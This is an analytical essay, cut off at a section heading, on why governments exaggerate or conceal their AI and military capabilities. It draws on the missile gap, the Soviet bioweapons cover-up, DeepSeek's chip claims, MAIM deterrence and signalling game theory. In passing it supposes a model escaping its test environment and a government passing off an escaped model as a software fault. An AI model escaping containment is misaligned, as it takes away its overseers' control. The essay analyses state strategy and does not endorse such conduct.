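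In fact it had almost none. The first Soviet ICBM, known in the West as the SS-6, was huge and needed a lot of support equipment, and its fuel could not stay in the tanks for long. Khrushchev worried that an enemy could destroy it before launch, according to the memoirs excerpted in Time's *On Soviet Missile Development*. The Soviet government deployed a handful and waited for a smaller successor.

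American intelligence agencies didn't know about this decision. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the episode by Bird and Bird, lists their forecasts and the number of launchers that later analysis showed the Soviets had. The last set of estimates comes from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

| Soviet ICBM launchers | Joint estimate, Feb. 1960 | Air Force view, Feb. 1960 | Joint estimate, June 1961 | Joint estimate, Sept. 1961 | Actual |
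|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | | | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 50–100 | 10–25 (as of September) | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 100–200 | | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 150–300 | 75–125 | 91 |

The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* gives a lower figure of two deployed missiles at the end of 1960. The CIA's figure of four may include launchers at the test range.

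Khrushchev's words affected the American analysis at one identifiable point, when a June 1959 CIA paper on Soviet statements treated the start of mass production as fact. Much of the rest was American inference. Because the Soviets kept testing the SS-6, analysts assumed they meant to deploy it widely. The joint estimate of February 1960 then based its low figures on the output of one factory and its high figures on the output of two.

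By August 1960 the agencies had re-examined all their evidence and could not identify any operational launch site except the test range. The estimate they issued that month, the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, still contained forecasts for mid-1963 of 200 launchers (from the Army and Navy), 400 (from the director of the CIA) and 700 (from the Air Force). The Army's intelligence chief objected that much of the evidence was negative, and that dismissing it led to "unrealistic over-estimation". The Air Force thought the missiles were there but the United States had not found them. American spy planes had missed large parts of the country, and Soviet leaders had boasted that launch sites were easy to hide, which would explain why nobody could confirm Khrushchev's claim.

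Some Americans also had reasons to believe the high numbers. The Air Force could expect more money if the Soviet force was large, and John F. Kennedy, as a presidential candidate, used the gap against the party in power. The Arms Control Association argues that these interests reinforced each other. Khrushchev could hardly have planned that, but it gave his claims an audience in Washington that they might not have had otherwise.

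Satellite photographs then showed how small the Soviet missile force was. In August 1960 the first fully successful American spy satellite brought back more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes. The pictures didn't settle the question at once, because analysts had to check everywhere missiles might be to show that there were few. Over the next year they checked suspected sites one by one and found that many had no missiles or were only in the early stages of construction. In May 1961 the CIA circulated a report in which Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, called the missile gap a hoax. In September the intelligence agencies cut their estimate of the existing force to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the Air Force still put it at about 50.

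### What the bluff gained and cost Moscow

When Khrushchev's son asked him why he exaggerated the number of Soviet missiles, he answered that the number "wasn't so important" and that what mattered was for Americans to believe in Soviet power, according to the Arms Control Association. Many Americans did believe in it for about four years. A CIA study concluded that deceptive claims helped make up for the Soviet decision not to rush production of long-range bombers and missiles. The Soviets saved money, or at least delayed spending it, by not buying hundreds of clumsy first-generation missiles, and they still got some of the prestige of owning them.

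It is harder to show that the bluff deterred anyone, since this record has no sign that the United States was about to attack. The bluff also failed in Berlin, where the six-month deadline passed without the treaty Khrushchev wanted. The CIA history that Bird and Bird reprint attributes this to NATO's united response.

The harm from the Soviet bluff is easier to see, though some writers attribute too much to it. The United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, but Bird and Bird trace this to the Soviet missile test and Sputnik in 1957. Both were real, and they came more than a year before the Soviet claim of mass production. Washington would have been alarmed even if the Soviet Union had been honest. The exaggeration then prolonged the alarm and helped the people who wanted to spend more.

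In October 1961 the Kennedy administration publicly exposed the Soviet bluff. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, said in a speech printed in Time's *Our Real Strength* that even after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could hit back at least as hard as the Soviets could hit first. Kennedy approved the speech so that it would reach Khrushchev during a party congress, according to the Atlantic Council's *Berlin 1961*.

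Mihalka thinks this humiliation led to a much more dangerous gamble. Khrushchev now had to repair a weakness that everyone knew about, his new ICBMs weren't ready, and in 1962 he secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, within range of the United States. The timing fits, but Mihalka admits that there is little direct evidence of Soviet strategic aims and that he has to infer them from what Soviet leaders said and did. Khrushchev had other reasons for sending the missiles, including defending Cuba.

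### How exaggeration backfires

The missile case suggests a simple condition for an overstatement to pay. Suppose that looking stronger is worth $g$ a year to a state, that its rival learns the truth after $T$ years, and that the rival's response leaves the state worse off by $L$ in the long run. The state gains only if

$$gT > L.$$

The benefit of a bluff ends when the rival learns the truth, but the rival keeps the weapons it built while it believed the bluff. Bluffing is therefore most tempting just before the rival makes a decision it can't easily reverse. If Washington were about to approve a very large sale of chips to China, China would need Washington to believe a false claim about Chinese models only until the chips arrived.

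Governments have sometimes tried to take back an exaggeration when they saw it backfiring. In the late 1930s, inflated figures for German forces in the British press were pushing Britain to rearm, so the Germans began a new deception to suggest that their programme would only match the British one. At an air show in 1955, the Soviets flew 29 long-range bombers past Western visitors, though later estimates put the operational force at ten. When an American general visited the following year, they showed him seven heavy bombers, an obsolescent engine factory and a transport plant. Mihalka, who describes both cases, thinks the Soviets wanted to bring American projections back down.

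Being caught bluffing also makes a state's later claims less useful, including the true ones. Suppose a receiver thinks a rival is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong state always claims to be strong, and the receiver expects a weak one to do so 20% of the time. After hearing the claim, the receiver should put the chance that the rival is strong at $0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2)$, or about 83%. If it then catches the rival bluffing and decides that a weak state would make the claim 80% of the time, the same claim should move it from even odds to only about 56%. In January 1962 the Soviet defence minister argued for Soviet strength by pointing out that Kennedy had admitted the two sides were equal. By then, an American admission was presumably more convincing than another Soviet boast.

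Reputation explains only part of the change. Once the United States could count Soviet launchers by satellite, it had much less need for Soviet statements about their number, honest or not.

### Could the same bluff work with AI?

Exaggerating the capabilities of a model on public sale would not work for long. The rival can test the model, so the state has in effect accepted Khrushchev's shooting match. In the condition above, $T$ might be a few weeks, which is long enough to influence a summit or a vote, but not to benefit from the claim for four years.

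A state can more easily overstate the capabilities of models that its developers keep private. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and it observes that Chinese developers, who used to publish the weights of their best models, seem to be moving towards keeping them private. If both trends continue, outsiders will be able to test a smaller share of the most capable models. A government could then respond to any disappointing public model by claiming to have a better one in secret, much as Soviet leaders said that their missiles were hidden.

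Claims about AI capabilities can't be checked with any obvious equivalent of the satellite. One CIA analyst calculated that a large Soviet missile force would have needed up to 500,000 construction workers, so their absence was a clue that no such force existed. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that AI has no visible indicator comparable to a missile count. Progress sits in datasets, code and private computing clusters, and a developer can conceal code or disclose it selectively.

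Computing power sets some limit on what a state can plausibly claim. Anthropic cites an analysis that the Chinese company Huawei would produce only 4% as much total computing power in 2026 as the American chip designer Nvidia. A Chinese official who claimed to be running more powerful AI on a larger scale than the Americans would have to explain where the chips came from. The official could answer that Chinese engineers had found a way to run better AI with less computing power, and an outsider would struggle to disprove it.

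An AI model is also easier to replicate than a missile. The Soviet Union had a working ICBM in 1957, but it still had to build every additional one, and Khrushchev exaggerated how many it had. A developer with one working model can copy it at once and run as many copies as it has chips for. So a state bluffing about AI would probably lie more about whether a capability exists or how reliable it is than about how many copies it has. A rival that believes the lie has to assume that large-scale use could follow quickly.

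Rapid progress in AI might also protect a state that lies. A claim that is false in March may be true by September, before anyone has disproved it. Mihalka's test for strategic deception is whether a state keeps up a claim for years without having the capability, so it would miss most exaggerations about AI. A state that falsely claims capabilities it expects to have soon takes a smaller risk than Khrushchev did, provided that its engineers succeed in building them.

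Overstating AI capabilities looks at least as likely to backfire as overstating missile capabilities was. A rival that thinks it is behind can put more money into its own programme within weeks, and it may also test less before release. In his chapter of the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that competition already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety. A false report of a rival's breakthrough would add to that pressure, just as a true one would. An alarmed government might consider preventive action against the supposed leader.

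Some people in the United States also benefit when the rival looks frightening, as some did in 1960. American AI companies that want subsidies, lighter regulation or tighter export controls have a better case if China seems close behind. Their warnings may be correct, but people in Washington would be ready to repeat an exaggerated Chinese claim.

### Official claims in 2025 and 2026

Governments have talked about their AI strength, but it is difficult to show that they said more than they believed. Trump has resisted new guardrails for fear of losing the American lead, which assumes that there is one. Anthropic says that estimates put the best American models at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. If that is right, claiming to lead isn't an overstatement, though a claim about the size of the lead might be.

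The clearest candidate for a Chinese overstatement is the official line that export controls are futile. It would be an overstatement only if officials believe the controls are holding Chinese AI back while implying that they aren't. Anthropic uses the word "likely" to show that its view of their motive is an inference. The officials may sincerely think that Chinese companies will eventually find a way around the controls, and that forecast is hard to call a lie about present models. An official in either country who repeats a company's inflated claim because he believes it is making an honest error.

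For the missile gap, historians can compare what Moscow said with what it knew, using a count of launchers, reports from a Soviet colonel and the remark that Khrushchev's son remembered. No comparable evidence is available for these claims about AI, such as an internal Chinese assessment that contradicts the public line. Such an assessment could exist and stay secret for decades, as many American estimates of Soviet missiles did. Both governments have a motive to exaggerate, but there is no proof that either has done so deliberately.

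## Why would a state understate them?

A reputation for strong AI can provoke a rival to arm, tighten its export controls or attack. A government that expects this may describe its models as ordinary or say nothing about them. A government may also want to hide a weapon that works best as a surprise, a method that a rival could copy or counter, or the fact that it has broken a promise.

### Avoiding sabotage and attack

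Preventive action is the response a leading state has most reason to fear. It means sabotage, attack or other coercion to stop the state before it becomes stronger. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will do this to any rival that gets close to superintelligence, which it defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the danger to come when AI systems design their own successors with little human involvement, because the state running them could then pull far ahead very quickly. That state might lose control of its AI, which would endanger every other country, or keep control and be able to dominate them. Either way, its rivals would have good reason to stop it, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the rivals could. Spies would find out about the project, and insiders or hackers would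 then quietly sabotage the training. If that failed, the rivals could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and eventually use missiles. Building the data centre underground would take three to five times as long, and saboteurs could strike during construction.

If every state understands this, the argument goes, none will make an open bid for dominance. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. The comparison is loose, because in nuclear deterrence states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to attack a project that has not yet harmed anyone.

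Jacob Stokes, an American security analyst, wrote in 2026 that if China was the first to come close to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks), the US government should consider military strikes on the data centres involved. In March of that year, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain as part of a war. The bombing had nothing to do with stopping superintelligence, but it showed that a government may treat a data centre as a target. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) presents a game-theoretic model in which the United States and China sabotage each other, although both would grow faster if they cooperated. This is weak evidence because the model starts from a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever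 the other does.

A rival would decide whether to attack a state's AI project based on what it believes about the project, so a state close to superintelligence has a strong motive to seem further away. Jason Ross Arnold makes this point in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He thinks China might release false information to make its AI look less advanced, which would be rational for China even though it would make the standoff less stable.

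Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to make states more open. A government whose data centres only run consumer chatbots would want to show this, perhaps by allowing inspections, so that nobody attacks them by mistake. That seems right for a government with nothing to hide, but one that is secretly training something much more dangerous would like its rival to believe that it only runs chatbots too. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller's ways to avert an attack include hiding facilities, so that an attack is less likely to succeed, and offering transparency, so that a rival sees less reason to attack.

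Understatement might not protect a state for long if its rival is frightened enough. Suppose the rival thinks being dominated would be 20 times as bad for it as carrying out a successful sabotage campaign and suffering any retaliation. It would then do better to attack if it thought there was more than a 5% chance that the project was about to succeed. A state with an enormous data centre would struggle to keep its rival's estimate below 5% by denying everything, even if the denial was true.

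### Can a rival see how close a project is?

Arnold's main objection to MAIM is that rivals may not see enough to know when to act. Even a rival that can see the chips and data centres may miss a large advance from better algorithms. He also worries that a breakthrough could come faster than intelligence agencies can work, and that they would have to watch many laboratories at many sites. Spying could also make matters worse, because the spies a state sends to monitor a rival's progress can steal its methods.

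Arnold's example of a surprise is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model came out in January 2025. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. If American agencies could miss a company that published its research, they might also miss a secret project. Arnold also imagines the opposite mistake, in which Washington sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and concludes that China is about to pull ahead.

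Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility is a problem with any race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts their proposals. They argue that frontier development needs billions of dollars of hardware in data centres so large and hot that a state can't easily bury them, and that most AI companies have lax security, which helps foreign spies. They say that in most projections, AI research done by AI takes months or years to reach superintelligence, so rivals would have time to act. Agreed checks could gradually supplement spying. If a state fortified its project and refused all transparency, its rivals could take that as a sign of its intentions.

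This reply is more convincing about whether a project exists than about what it has achieved. Satellite images may reveal a large data centre, but they don't show whether the model inside is a slightly better chatbot or can already do the work of an AI researcher. How much a rival could learn from chip accounting or site inspections is a separate question. Hendrycks and Khoja also accept that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict. So even if they are right that MAIM did not create the problem, a state near superintelligence still has something to gain by understating its progress.

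### Keeping controls loose and people calm

A state that depends on foreign technology may want its supplier to think that existing restrictions are working. American chip controls show how valuable this can be. In October 2022 the United States banned the sale to China of AI chips that exceeded certain limits on both processing power and the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia then made versions that exchanged data more slowly, the A800 and H800, and sold them to China legally. According to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, officials had realised by December 2022 that the controls would not have the intended effect, but they did not ban these chips until October 2023. Every month of delay helped Chinese developers a great deal, so they had no reason to tell Washington how useful the H800 was.

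In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas presents the argument for concealment from a Chinese planner's point of view. He thinks China would hide its weaknesses, such as the share of its chips that are defective, to stop American officials from judging where the controls hurt. It would also hide its strengths. It could put a large cluster of chips at an aluminium smelter or near a hydroelectric dam, where heavy electricity use would attract little attention. It could also keep a breakthrough quiet until it had fully developed the capability, so that the United States found out one or two years late.

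Harithas even suspects that one of China's public targets was a feint. China aimed to have 300 exaflops of computing power in a national network by 2025 (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second). By his estimate, the main American AI companies already had about 8,840 exaflops at the end of 2024, roughly 30 times as much. A target like that signals ambition without causing much alarm. But it could also be an ordinary target for one government network that never included most of the country's chips. Harithas doesn't offer evidence that officials chose it to deceive anyone, and he doesn't identify a hidden cluster. His argument shows what China could gain from concealment, but not that China has concealed anything.

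A government may also understate its AI capabilities to its own public. If it admits a new model can help make a weapon, or that its engineers can't fully control the model, it may face demands to stop the project. Foreign governments may then ask to inspect it, and voters may ask why nobody told them sooner. Officials can avoid this pressure by calling a result preliminary or an incident minor. Unlike the other motives, this one doesn't require a foreign enemy, so it could lead a government to understate a danger even to an ally.

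### Feigning weakness to keep a surprise

In the autumn of 1950, American-led United Nations forces were advancing into North Korea, and China wanted to stop them from reaching its border. It issued warnings through its newspapers and through a diplomatic channel that the Americans distrusted, but it hid the troops whose presence would have made the warnings believable. They crossed into Korea over mountain roads, marched mostly at night and stood still when an aircraft appeared. Officers could shoot anyone who moved while it was overhead. In late November, American commanders thought they faced at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers". There were more than 300,000, and they defeated the offensive that General Douglas MacArthur launched on 24 November.

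Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, asks why China didn't show its army and perhaps avoid the war. He argues that a strong state wants two incompatible things in a crisis. It wants its rival to think it is strong, to get a better deal, but if war is coming, it wants the rival to think it is weak and come unprepared. If China had revealed its troops, American aircraft could have attacked them before they reached the battlefield.

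Two states that dispute \$100 can again illustrate his model. State A knows whether it is strong or weak, and state B thinks the two are equally likely. A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or fights. Fighting costs each side \$10. If B decides to fight, it can spend another \$10 on mobilising. A strong A beats an unprepared B 90% of the time but a mobilised B only 60% of the time. For a weak A, the figures are 20% and 15%.

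Mobilising therefore gains B 30 percentage points against a strong opponent and only 5 against a weak one. With \$100 at stake, each point is worth \$1. If B thinks the chance that A is strong is $q$, mobilising is worthwhile when

$$30q + 5(1-q) > 10,$$

which means when $q$ is above 0.2. In one equilibrium of this game, a weak A always demands \$44. A strong A sometimes demands \$80, which reveals its strength, and sometimes copies the weak A.

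| A strong A demands | Chance that B fights | A gets if B accepts | A's average result from war | A's average overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$80, revealing its strength | 90% | \$80 | \$50, since B mobilises | \$53 |
| \$44, as a weak A would | 25% | \$44 | \$80, since B is unprepared | \$53 |

Pretending to be weak gets a strong A a worse deal if B accepts, but a much better outcome in war if B refuses. The strong A does equally well whether or not it pretends, and it pretends a quarter of the time. That is just often enough that B, on hearing the modest demand, puts the chance of facing a strong A at 20%, and still doesn't mobilise.

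Slantchev finds, surprisingly, that a strong state feigns weakness less often when mobilising becomes more useful against a strong opponent, even though a successful deception is then worth more. If mobilising gained B 55 points instead of 30, B would mobilise whenever it thought the chance of facing a strong A was above 10%, and a strong A could feign weakness only about 11% of the time without provoking it. A strong A would feign weakness more often if mobilising became more expensive. At \$15 instead of \$10, B would need to be much more suspicious before it acted, and a strong A would feign weakness two thirds of the time. By this logic, understating a model's hacking ability is most attractive when the rival finds it expensive to prepare against it, for example because it would have to replace old software across its whole power grid.

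American officials in 1950 reasoned that if China were serious about fighting, it would have made visible preparations. They saw none and concluded that China was probably bluffing. Slantchev shows why a state's failure to display strength is poor evidence that it is weak. He doesn't claim that his model fully explains the case, and he allows that by November Mao may have thought war was inevitable. He also suggests that democracies find it harder to feign weakness because open debate reveals how willing they are to fight. That argument concerns resolve, but something similar may hold for AI capability because American companies currently publish detailed test results and Chinese companies publish less.

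Surprise is also valuable outside war. If an intelligence agency uses a model to read a rival's messages, the model remains useful only while the rival keeps sending them the same way. The agency would want the rival to underestimate the model for as long as possible, and may have no plan to ever reveal what the model can do.

### When disclosure spoils the capability

Some capabilities depend on secrecy. During the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. American leaders kept this secret because they feared the Soviets would make the submarines quieter. A spy ring eventually told the Soviets, and the United States needed years to recover some of its lost tracking ability. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) uses this case to explain why governments hesitate to reveal even an impressive advantage.

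The title refers to the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country, but hasn't yet told the Americans. A secret weapon can't deter anyone, but a state that wants to reveal one has the same problem Japan had in 1904. Its rival may not believe a bare claim, and proof may help the rival prepare.

Green and Long suggest that the choice to reveal or hide a capability should depend on whether the state has another way to do the same job and how easily the rival could respond. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States had an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING that could interfere with Soviet military communications, including those that controlled nuclear forces. The capability was very hard to replace and the Soviets could fix the weaknesses fairly easily, so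 the Americans kept it secret. In 1983, after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration revealed that it had been listening to Soviet air defence radio. The United States had other ways of listening, the Soviets would find it hard to change their procedures, and the recordings showed that Moscow was lying about the airliner.

In *Conceal or Reveal* (winter 2019–20), Green and Long argue that in a long peacetime rivalry, a state can gain politically by revealing a secret capability and looking strong, even if it loses some advantage in a future war. Earlier researchers had mostly thought that states have little reason to reveal such capabilities. A state can also reveal part of a secret. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked while apparently feeding them false details about how. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of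 a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, adds that under total secrecy, crews can never practise with a weapon in realistic conditions and may use it badly.

These two considerations give different answers for different AI capabilities. Suppose a government's model has found one unknown flaw in the software that runs a rival's air defences. The government should hide the flaw, because it may be irreplaceable and the rival can repair it as soon as it knows where to look. But if the model finds new flaws every week, the government loses little by revealing one. It might then be willing to admit that the model is good at hacking while concealing the particular flaws it has found.

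Training methods are a different kind of secret. If a company discovers a much cheaper way to train models, the method still works after a rival learns about it, but the rival can use it too. Even an accurate test score can help the rival by showing that an approach it had given up on can succeed. A government might therefore understate a result to avoid showing competitors which approaches to pursue, even if it doesn't plan to use the model against anyone.

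### DeepSeek's chips and the \$5.6 million model

The best-known dispute about possible concealment in AI is over the resources DeepSeek used. Its technical paper for V3, the model it released in December 2024, reported 2.788 million hours of H800 chip time, which comes to \$5.576 million at \$2 an hour. After the company released R1 the following month, many people took the figure to mean that a small Chinese company had matched American models for almost nothing. Nvidia lost more than \$600 billion in market value in a day.

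SemiAnalysis, a consulting firm, then estimated that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had spent \$1.63 billion on servers. This is nearly 300 times the published \$5.6 million, but the two figures measure different things. As CSIS points out, DeepSeek stated clearly in its paper that its figure covered only the final training run. The figure left out hundreds of earlier experiments and was not the price of the whole computing system. Anyone who took it to be the cost of developing the model misread the paper.

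It is harder to tell whether DeepSeek told the truth about its chips. The more powerful H100 has never been legal to sell in China, so a company that had used H100s would have good reason to say it had used only H800s.

The best evidence for DeepSeek's account is its engineering. The H800's main weakness is the slow connection between chips, and the analyst Ben Thompson noted that many of DeepSeek's techniques are well suited to working around it. A company with plenty of H100s would have had less need to develop these techniques. Researchers in the United States have also reproduced some of DeepSeek's results, so the efficiency gains were real. CSIS concludes that a developer could train a model as good as V3 on H800s alone.

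However, SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, reported that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips from the same generation, including at least 10,000 H100s, and some Chinese news reports said that it had trained R1 on H100s. Smugglers could have supplied them. Industry sources told CSIS that large smuggling operations were running by early 2024, and some smugglers fooled inspectors by copying the serial numbers of servers already sent to China onto other machines. But outsiders can't check anonymous sources, and owning H100s would not show that DeepSeek had used them for V3. The public evidence that H800s were enough for V3 is much stronger than the evidence for any claim about what else the company owned.

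If DeepSeek did hide chips, outsiders would underestimate its computing power and overestimate how much its engineers could do with a given amount. China would then appear to have less hardware and more engineering skill than it does.

The lie would also be the company's, and might not serve the government. DeepSeek would want to avoid legal trouble, protect its suppliers and perhaps impress customers with its efficiency. The Chinese government might also want to keep smuggling routes open, but it might prefer to advertise the chips as proof that the controls had failed, or it might not know about them. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, was among the executives whose complaints about the chip bans undercut the official line that the controls are futile.

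Concealed breaches of export controls can be much larger than smuggling. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 3 million pieces of advanced AI chips for Huawei, which had ordered them through another company to get around the controls. Together they gave China the computing power of about a million H100s, while estimates of smuggled chips were typically in the tens of thousands. Until the scheme came to light in 2024, anyone who judged Chinese computing power from legal sales and a guess about smuggling would have greatly underestimated it.

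### A weapons programme that broke a treaty

The Soviet Union hid a far more serious breach for most of two decades. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. It also took formal responsibility for the treaty's records, along with the United States and Britain. The convention came into force in 1975 with no system of inspections.

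By then the Soviets were already expanding their programme. Around 1974 they created Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to develop vaccines and other medical products. Some of its institutes really did, which made the cover convincing. But tens of thousands of people, at Biopreparat and in separate military laboratories, secretly worked to turn anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases into weapons. Many of them knew only their own part. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, but Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

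In April 1979 a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores into the air. At least 66 people died. The government said the victims had eaten or handled meat from infected animals, and the KGB, the Soviet security service, took away hospital records. Reports of the outbreak reached the West within months. In March 1980 the United States asked Moscow for an explanation, and Moscow again blamed infected meat.

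The story was false but reasonable, because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock and people can catch it from meat. American intelligence officials suspected a weapons accident, but some Western scientists found the Soviet account plausible, especially after Soviet doctors presented it in detail in the United States in 1988. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned against biological weapons, was one of the Western scientists who found it plausible. Without access to the city, outsiders could not prove either account.

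The secret began to come out in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He described the organisation's real purpose, including work on plague as a weapon. Britain and the United States had already suspected a programme, but now a senior witness could tell them which institutes to ask about. They privately confronted the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in 1990. In January 1991 British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites, where they saw equipment that made little sense for vaccine research. Their hosts kept them out of some areas and continued to deny that there was a weapons programme.

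The admission came only after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme to the United States in early 1992. He banned it by decree in April. In May he said that military work had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, which happened while he was the Communist Party's chief in that region. Alibek left for the United States later that year and gave a much fuller account.

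Physical evidence confirmed that the spores came from the military laboratory. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples hidden from the KGB, and the samples showed that the victims had breathed in the spores. Meselson took a team to the city in 1992 and mapped where victims had been on the day of the release. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and animals had died further along the same line. His team's findings helped to disprove the official account, which he had once thought plausible.

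Outsiders could not confirm the Soviet programme until about 14 years after the treaty came into force, and the government admitted it after 17. The accident alone didn't expose it, because investigators needed people from inside the country to rule out the innocent explanation. The change of government also mattered, because Gorbachev's officials kept denying the programme after Pasechnik described it. The disclosure was still incomplete, and Russia never opened its military biological laboratories to the foreign visits it had agreed to in September 1992.

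A secret AI programme would have some of the same protection. Its equipment would have civilian uses, as Biopreparat's did, and a government could explain an escaped model as a software fault, much as Moscow blamed the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak on tainted meat. But many of the people who know most about frontier AI work for private companies and can change jobs, which Soviet weapons scientists could rarely do. A state that wanted to hide its best models for a decade would probably have to move those people into a closed programme, and a rival could notice if they suddenly stopped publishing research.

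## Which way will a state lean when it has reasons for both?

A reputation for strong AI may stop a rival from coercing a government, but it may also provoke the rival to impose controls or attack. The government has to guess which effect is larger, and so does anyone trying to work out whether its reports overstate or understate its capabilities.

### When boasting pays

Take some invented numbers. A government thinks that looking strong would cut the chance of coercion by 20 percentage points. Coercion would cost it 10 units, so the reputation saves 2 units on average. But looking strong would also raise the chance of export controls or an attack by $x$ points, and either would cost 30. The government prefers to look strong only if

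$$0.20 \times 10 > \frac{x}{100} \times 30,$$

which means if $x$ is below about 6.7. A rise of 5 points would cost 1.5 units and leave the government slightly better off. A rise of 10 points would cost 3 and leave it worse off. If the harsher response cost 100 units instead of 30, even a rise of 2 points would cancel the benefit. So a state that fears missiles on its data centres should lean towards understatement, while one that expects nothing worse than a trade dispute can afford to boast.

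Iran's nuclear programme shows how quickly the balance can change. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) recounts how Iran visibly improved its ability to make weapons-grade uranium, while its officials publicly praised the power this gave them. At first this seems to have discouraged a stronger American response to attacks by Iran's proxies. As Iran's other forces grew weaker during 2024, the programme became more valuable to its leaders as protection, but they probably also came to think that showing it off could invite an attack.

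The calculation assumes that the rival believes the boast. Suppose the rival initially gives the state a 50% chance of being strong, every strong state claims to be strong, and the chance of coercion falls by the full 20 points only if the rival is certain. If no weak state bluffs, the claim has its full effect. If half of the weak states bluff, the rival's estimate rises only to 67%, a third of the way to certainty, and the boast saves about 0.7 units instead of 2. If every weak state bluffs, the estimate stays at 50% and the boast saves nothing.

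The provocation shrinks in the same proportion, so the threshold stays at 6.7 points while the gain from boasting falls to zero. The states may have to keep boasting anyway, because a rival that expects every state to boast could take silence as a sign of weakness.

### One statement, two audiences

Often, one listener would punish weakness and a different one would punish strength. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows when an unverified statement can be credible to both. In the paper's model, the sender knows which of two things is true. Each listener chooses between two actions and wants to take the one that fits the truth.

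Suppose a government's AI is either strong or weak. A neighbour would attack only if it thought the AI was weak, and a superpower would impose export controls only if it thought the AI was strong. The numbers in the table, which are also invented, show what the government gains or loses when either listener acts on the truth instead of its opposite.

| The government's AI is | Neighbour acts on the truth | Superpower acts on the truth | Both do |
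|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | +5 | −2 | +3 |
| Weak | −2 | +5 | +3 |

A government with a strong AI programme has a valuable project that a rival could destroy, but it can survive export controls because it makes its own chips. A government with a weak programme has little to destroy, but it is more vulnerable to export controls because it depends on imported chips.

In private, the government will always tell the neighbour it is strong and the superpower it is weak, so neither learns anything. In public it has to tell both the same thing. A lie would gain it 2 units with one listener and lose it 5 with the other, so it tells the truth and both can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline, and it requires the total in each row to be positive. If the fives and twos were swapped, both totals would be −3, and the government could not speak credibly to either listener, in public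 or in private.

A second audience can also ruin an otherwise honest conversation. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a summit where all the negotiating statements are public, so the leaders try to impress the public and tell each other little. An American official might admit to a Chinese counterpart that a model had escaped from its test environment, because both want to find the copies. The official would be much less willing to say so on television, where Congress and the developer's investors would hear it. On this reasoning, the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed in September to set up would carry more information if its messages stayed private.

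Foreign buyers can discourage a government from exaggerating, because they may test a claim meant to impress a rival's generals and take their business elsewhere if it proves false.

The government may still prefer to say nothing, even when both audiences would believe it. Suppose that, while in doubt about the AI's strength, the neighbour is too cautious to attack and the superpower won't impose controls because it doesn't want to lose chip sales. Silence then prevents both an attack and controls. On the table's scale, silence is worth 5 to the government whether its AI is strong or weak, compared with 3 for telling the truth publicly and being believed. Farrell and Gibbons illustrate this with a boss who has two candidates for one promotion. By refusing to say who will get it, the boss may keep both from leaving.

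*Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* studies a country in this position, with one adversary inclined to attack a weak country and another inclined to strike one that is becoming strong. Whether ambiguity is stable depends on how hawkish the adversaries are and how good their intelligence is. *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, a laboratory study by Battaglini and Makarov, found clear evidence that adding a second audience changes what a sender communicates. More information got through when the theory allowed for honest messages, as in games with one audience.

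### Keeping a rival in doubt on purpose

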